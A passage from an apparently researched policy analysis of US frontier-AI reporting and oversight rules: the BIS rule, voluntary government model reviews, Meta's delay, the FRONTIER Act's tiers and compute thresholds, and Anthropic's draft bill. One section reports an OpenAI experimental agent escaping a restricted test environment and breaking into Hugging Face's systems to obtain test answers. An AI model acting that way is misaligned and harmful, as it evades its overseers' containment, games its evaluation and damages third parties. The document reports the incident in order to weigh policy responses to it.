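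In the public summary of its comment, Mozilla complained that BIS had not adequately considered the open-source community, but it did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule. It suggested additional questions about training data and about red-team results concerning bias, security vulnerabilities and other concrete harms. It also wanted BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with AI companies and open-source developers.

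Mozilla also invests in startups, and had put $35 million into responsible technology companies through its venture fund and an accelerator program. That is far less than Andreessen Horowitz invests, but Mozilla's example shows that an investor in small companies could support both open models and federal reporting.

### Voluntary reviews and Meta's delay

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews, under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks.

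Testing what a model can do is closer than counting operations to what Meta and Hugging Face asked for in 2024. But the benchmark and the threshold for review are secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Letting outsiders do that was the main point of Hugging Face's proposal.

By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models for review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relied on a New York Times report. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May. Meta said it shared the administration's goal of secure frontier AI, was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. In *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, Kuo (2026) described the negotiations with the Commerce Department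 as tense and wrote that CAISI would receive the models.

Meta did not say which details were causing the delay. It had asked the government to speed up the work of CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so it probably did not object to federal testing in principle. But letting officials examine an unreleased model is a bigger step than answering BIS's questions about it would have been. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reviews as voluntary "at least in name", which seems fair because the administration was emailing the last company to refuse.

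There seems to be no public report that Meta has since signed the agreement. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026) reported that Meta staff were due to discuss voluntary testing with Trump's advisers on August 4. In late September, Meta signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

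A company that hands over an unreleased model also has to trust whoever receives it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Those concerns make CCIA's 2024 request for clear rules on handling confidential information look more reasonable.

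Meta still publicly supports open models, most recently by signing the July 2026 letter defending them. The White House testing framework reportedly excludes these models, which is convenient for developers like Meta but hard to justify on safety grounds, given what Meta had told NTIA about regaining control of published weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test. The agent then broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get the test answers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident highlighted the growing risks as AI systems become more autonomous. He did not endorse any particular form of federal oversight in that remark.

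The incident counts against part of what Hugging Face had proposed two years earlier. It had wanted the strictest scrutiny for models with many users or a lot of cloud computing behind them, and requirements that depended on how people used a model. This agent was still experimental and did its damage during its developer's internal testing, so a duty that begins when a product goes on sale would have come too late. The BIS rule might not have prevented the break-in either, but it applied during development, and BIS could have asked how OpenAI contained its models while testing them.

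## Do reporting rules favor large companies and discourage open release?

### What a report costs next to a training run

The claim that paperwork favors incumbents is correct as a general point about regulation, because complying with a rule costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Somebody has to read the rule, work out whether it applies, collect the answers and have a lawyer check them. If this costs $50,000 a year, it takes 5% of the budget of a startup that spends $1 million, but is negligible for a company with $100 billion in revenue. The large company also already has a compliance department, while at the startup the work may fall on a founder.

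The argument that reporting rules favor large companies is much weaker against the BIS rule, which applied only to companies that trained models above 10^26 operations or had very large clusters. BIS's estimate works out to about 333 hours of reporting work a year per company, or about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, including overheads.

The training run costs far more. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in practice. A run at the threshold would then take

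10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour for each chip, toward the low end of rental prices in 2024, the run would cost about $140 million before salaries, data and failed experiments. The report would add about 0.04% to that cost. CCIA thought BIS had vastly underestimated the work, but even if the report took ten times as many hours, all billed by outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour, the company would pay about $3.3 million, or 2.4% of the cost of one run.

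LawAI, the institute Bullock writes for, drew a similar distinction in comments on a California policy report. It saw more reason to worry about holding back innovation among the many small startups trying to bring AI into fields such as health care than in frontier development, where a few large companies receive large, stable investments.

### A fixed threshold and falling prices

The argument that reporting rules favor large companies gets stronger over time. If the price of computation fell by a third every year, the $140 million training run would cost less than $30 million after four years, and many more startups could afford one. Forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 run as high as 148. A rule that covers 15 companies in its first year could later cover many more without a vote to extend it.

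Officials can prevent this by raising the threshold. EO 14110 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to do so but did not require it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could only raise them, so startups would face a lower threshold only if Congress passed another law.

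### From reporting to licensing

Some opponents worry less about reporting itself than about what might follow. Narayanan and colleagues thought the government's register of large training runs might lead to licensing or liability, though they also saw uses for it that were compatible with openness. They were skeptical of licensing because training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly drastic surveillance to catch unlicensed developers.

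Supporters of the BIS rule gave opponents some grounds for this worry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, wrote in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that the reported information might be crucial to being able to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". It wanted BIS to ask who could shut down a computing cluster, and how. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called the rule a "promising first step" and described how features built into chips could later support licensing, with permissions that expire if a user does something unapproved.

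In September 2026 the same institute and other groups signed a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding government standards. So it is fair to say that some advocates openly see reporting as a step toward stronger controls.

But the government can restrict models without a reporting rule. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, when no federal reporting rule existed. Drawing on that episode, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that officials already block models ad hoc, and that a formal mechanism which developers could quickly challenge in court would be much better.

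The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Developers might well prefer this to another directive like the one in June.

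The bill comes closest to licensing in its registration section. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement every year and paying a fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section contains no procedure for rejecting a statement.

### Would developers stop publishing weights?

Narayanan and colleagues concluded that the register was "not a deal breaker" for open models, all of which were then well below the threshold. They considered liability a much greater danger, because holding developers liable for anything others did with their models could amount to a ban on publishing weights. EO 14110 imposed no such liability.

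Some of BIS's questions would still have suited open developers badly, including the one about who owned and possessed a model's weights. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* raised the same problem as Mozilla, that open projects often have no clear owner. The think tank feared that central reporting would discourage contributors, but gave no example of a project where this had happened. The ownership question is easy for a company like Meta, which owns the weights and has to protect them until it publishes them, after which anybody may possess them. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the problem by asking large developers only about the security of "nonpublic model weights".

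Questions about safeguards are more awkward for open-weight developers. The developer of a closed model can report that it trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Users of an open-weight model can undo that training by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on their own examples). An honest report would therefore have to describe how the model behaves without its safeguards, and the results might look alarming enough that a cautious company would keep the model closed. But the main deterrent would then be the test result rather than the reporting rule, and the government has good reason to learn of such a result before anyone publishes the weights.

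The FRONTIER Act is unclear about modified versions of existing models. It counts the compute of the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a startup that fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model and must file the reports, even if it spent only a few thousand dollars on computing. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and Congress could fix it with one sentence. As written, the provision seems more likely than anything in the BIS rule to discourage the use of large open models.

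The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release requires a new risk assessment. The developer would have to publish a transparency report before or at the time of release, but would not have to wait for approval.

Open developers had some reason to expect restrictions in 2024. When the Commerce Department began its study of open models that February, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) included a question about whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail certain safety standards. In its report that July, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence and monitor the risks. The report was a victory for open developers, but its recommendation to collect evidence also supports reporting,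 which is one way to do so.

American companies kept publishing large models while EO 14110 was in force. xAI released Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, in March 2024. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July. Nvidia trained its model on about 9 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, about half the total for Meta's model.

These releases are good evidence that the order did not stop open development in general, but weaker evidence about the effect of the reporting duty, because all three models were below the threshold. Narayanan and colleagues had predicted that if reporting proved burdensome, some developers would try to stay just under the threshold. A company that did this, or shelved an open model to avoid the paperwork, would have had little reason to announce it, so the record can't rule out a chilling effect.

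In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open models warn against premature restrictions and argue that openness improves safety because many more researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is a good argument against banning open release, but it has little bearing on a duty to report, which leaves researchers just as free to examine a model once it is released. The White House's 2026 testing framework reportedly excludes open models, so developers of closed models now seem to carry the heavier federal burden.

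### Is compute a poor trigger?

The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance, which would change as models improved. Like Meta, it thought smaller models could be dangerous, and added that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat. It also pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had drafted guidelines that assessed risk by what a model could do.

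MIRI supported the rule but agreed that compute is an imperfect measure. It gave several reasons:

- better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months;
- fine-tuning can greatly improve a model in one area at little cost;
- software tools and better prompts can make a finished model more capable;
- a model can do better by using more compute while it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did.

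At the rate MIRI gives, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take only about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that it had advanced the frontier with models below the threshold. The critics of compute thresholds therefore seem to have been right about individual models.

Their alternative, a performance threshold, has a serious problem of its own, because nobody can measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. EO 14110 required developers to report training plans, and a developer can calculate the compute of a planned run in advance. A performance threshold would also increase the burden on startups, because every developer, including the smallest, would have to test its models to find out whether it was exempt. The AI Safety Institute's guidelines did not have this difficulty, since they advised developers on managing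 risk and did not determine who had to report.

Compute makes more sense as a simple first filter. It picks out a few companies, and officials can then use their test results to help judge which models are dangerous. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict the risk of a particular model, but thought the reports taken together could help the government understand the overall risks. MIRI considered compute the best measure available and wanted BIS to update the threshold regularly, lowering it if necessary.

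How low the reporting threshold should be depends on what happens to the companies above it. If including a harmless model costs its developer $50,000, and missing a dangerous one could lead to many deaths, the threshold should be fairly low. If the rule also brings audits and possible suspension, including a harmless model costs the developer much more, and the case for a high threshold is stronger.

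METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, supported the BIS rule partly because it was narrow. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) said the rule would give the government visibility into training plans, test results and security while affecting few organizations, "if any, at present". METR also noted a drafting mistake. BIS wanted to know how companies had acted to "improve performance" on red-team tests, but on a test of whether a model can help develop biological weapons, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested public benchmarks that BIS could ask about, which would have partly met Hugging Face's request for tests that outsiders can repeat.

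MIRI and the Future of Life Institute wanted to widen the rule. MIRI wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, asked for disclosure of unforeseen abilities within a week of discovery, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chaudhry also wanted the raw data from red-team tests, because companies usually report averages, which can hide a rare but catastrophic result.

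These additions would have given officials more information, but tracking chips and handing over raw data would take far more than 333 hours a year, making it harder to argue that reporting is a small burden. MIRI's request for details of employees who had recently left, made on security grounds, also seems intrusive for a routine report.

### Size tests in newer laws and bills

Lawmakers have since tried to protect small developers by considering revenue as well as compute. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses the threshold of 10^26 operations but places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

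Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the same revenue figure in their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to ArcaMax. Large developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as a dramatic expansion of a requirement in an Illinois bill. The draft also covered fraud, education and data centers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

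The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before. The money tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | transparency report for each new model; report of a serious safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large | also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | published risk framework; yearly audit; registration; summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
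| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with reports at least every six months |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte as saying the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers". That is mostly true, although the lowest tier has no revenue test and its fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, which could ruin a startup. The main report required in this tier is close to Andreessen Horowitz's own list of facts, with risk assessments added. Any company in the tier has also paid for an enormous training run, unless it qualifies only by fine-tuning someone else's model.

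A developer must pass both money tests to count as large, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

The bill's compute threshold is harder to defend. It requires transparency reports only for models above 10^26 operations, so a model below that would be exempt even if it were the most capable in the world. Only Congress could correct this, because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Of the bill's provisions, the threshold best protects startups but conflicts most with MIRI's advice.

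The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had pushed for a committee session that month to amend the bill and vote on it. He wanted to add language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17.

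### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and outside evaluators would not need a license. Bullock warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

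David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft from the opposite position. It reportedly sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also noted that the threshold is about 100 times below the compute associated with leading models.

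This objection is much stronger than the same objection to the BIS rule. Under the assumptions above, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a successful startup can raise. The threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, and Epoch AI already listed 33 models above it in mid-2025. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems exaggerated, because most AI startups build on other companies' models.

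Anthropic's own models are another reason to lower the threshold. Congress could combine a threshold of 10^25 with a spending test like the FRONTIER Act's. This would cover more of the capable models without burdening small companies, and seems better than using either one alone.

The draft is still a discussion text. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that it had gone to a small number of congressional offices and that Anthropic would rewrite the part on overriding state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again asked for federal rules in a letter on November 30 (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). A week later he conceded that the draft would have overridden too much state law and should not have looked like a finished bill (凤凰网科技, 2026, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*).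 He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, with federal rules mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.
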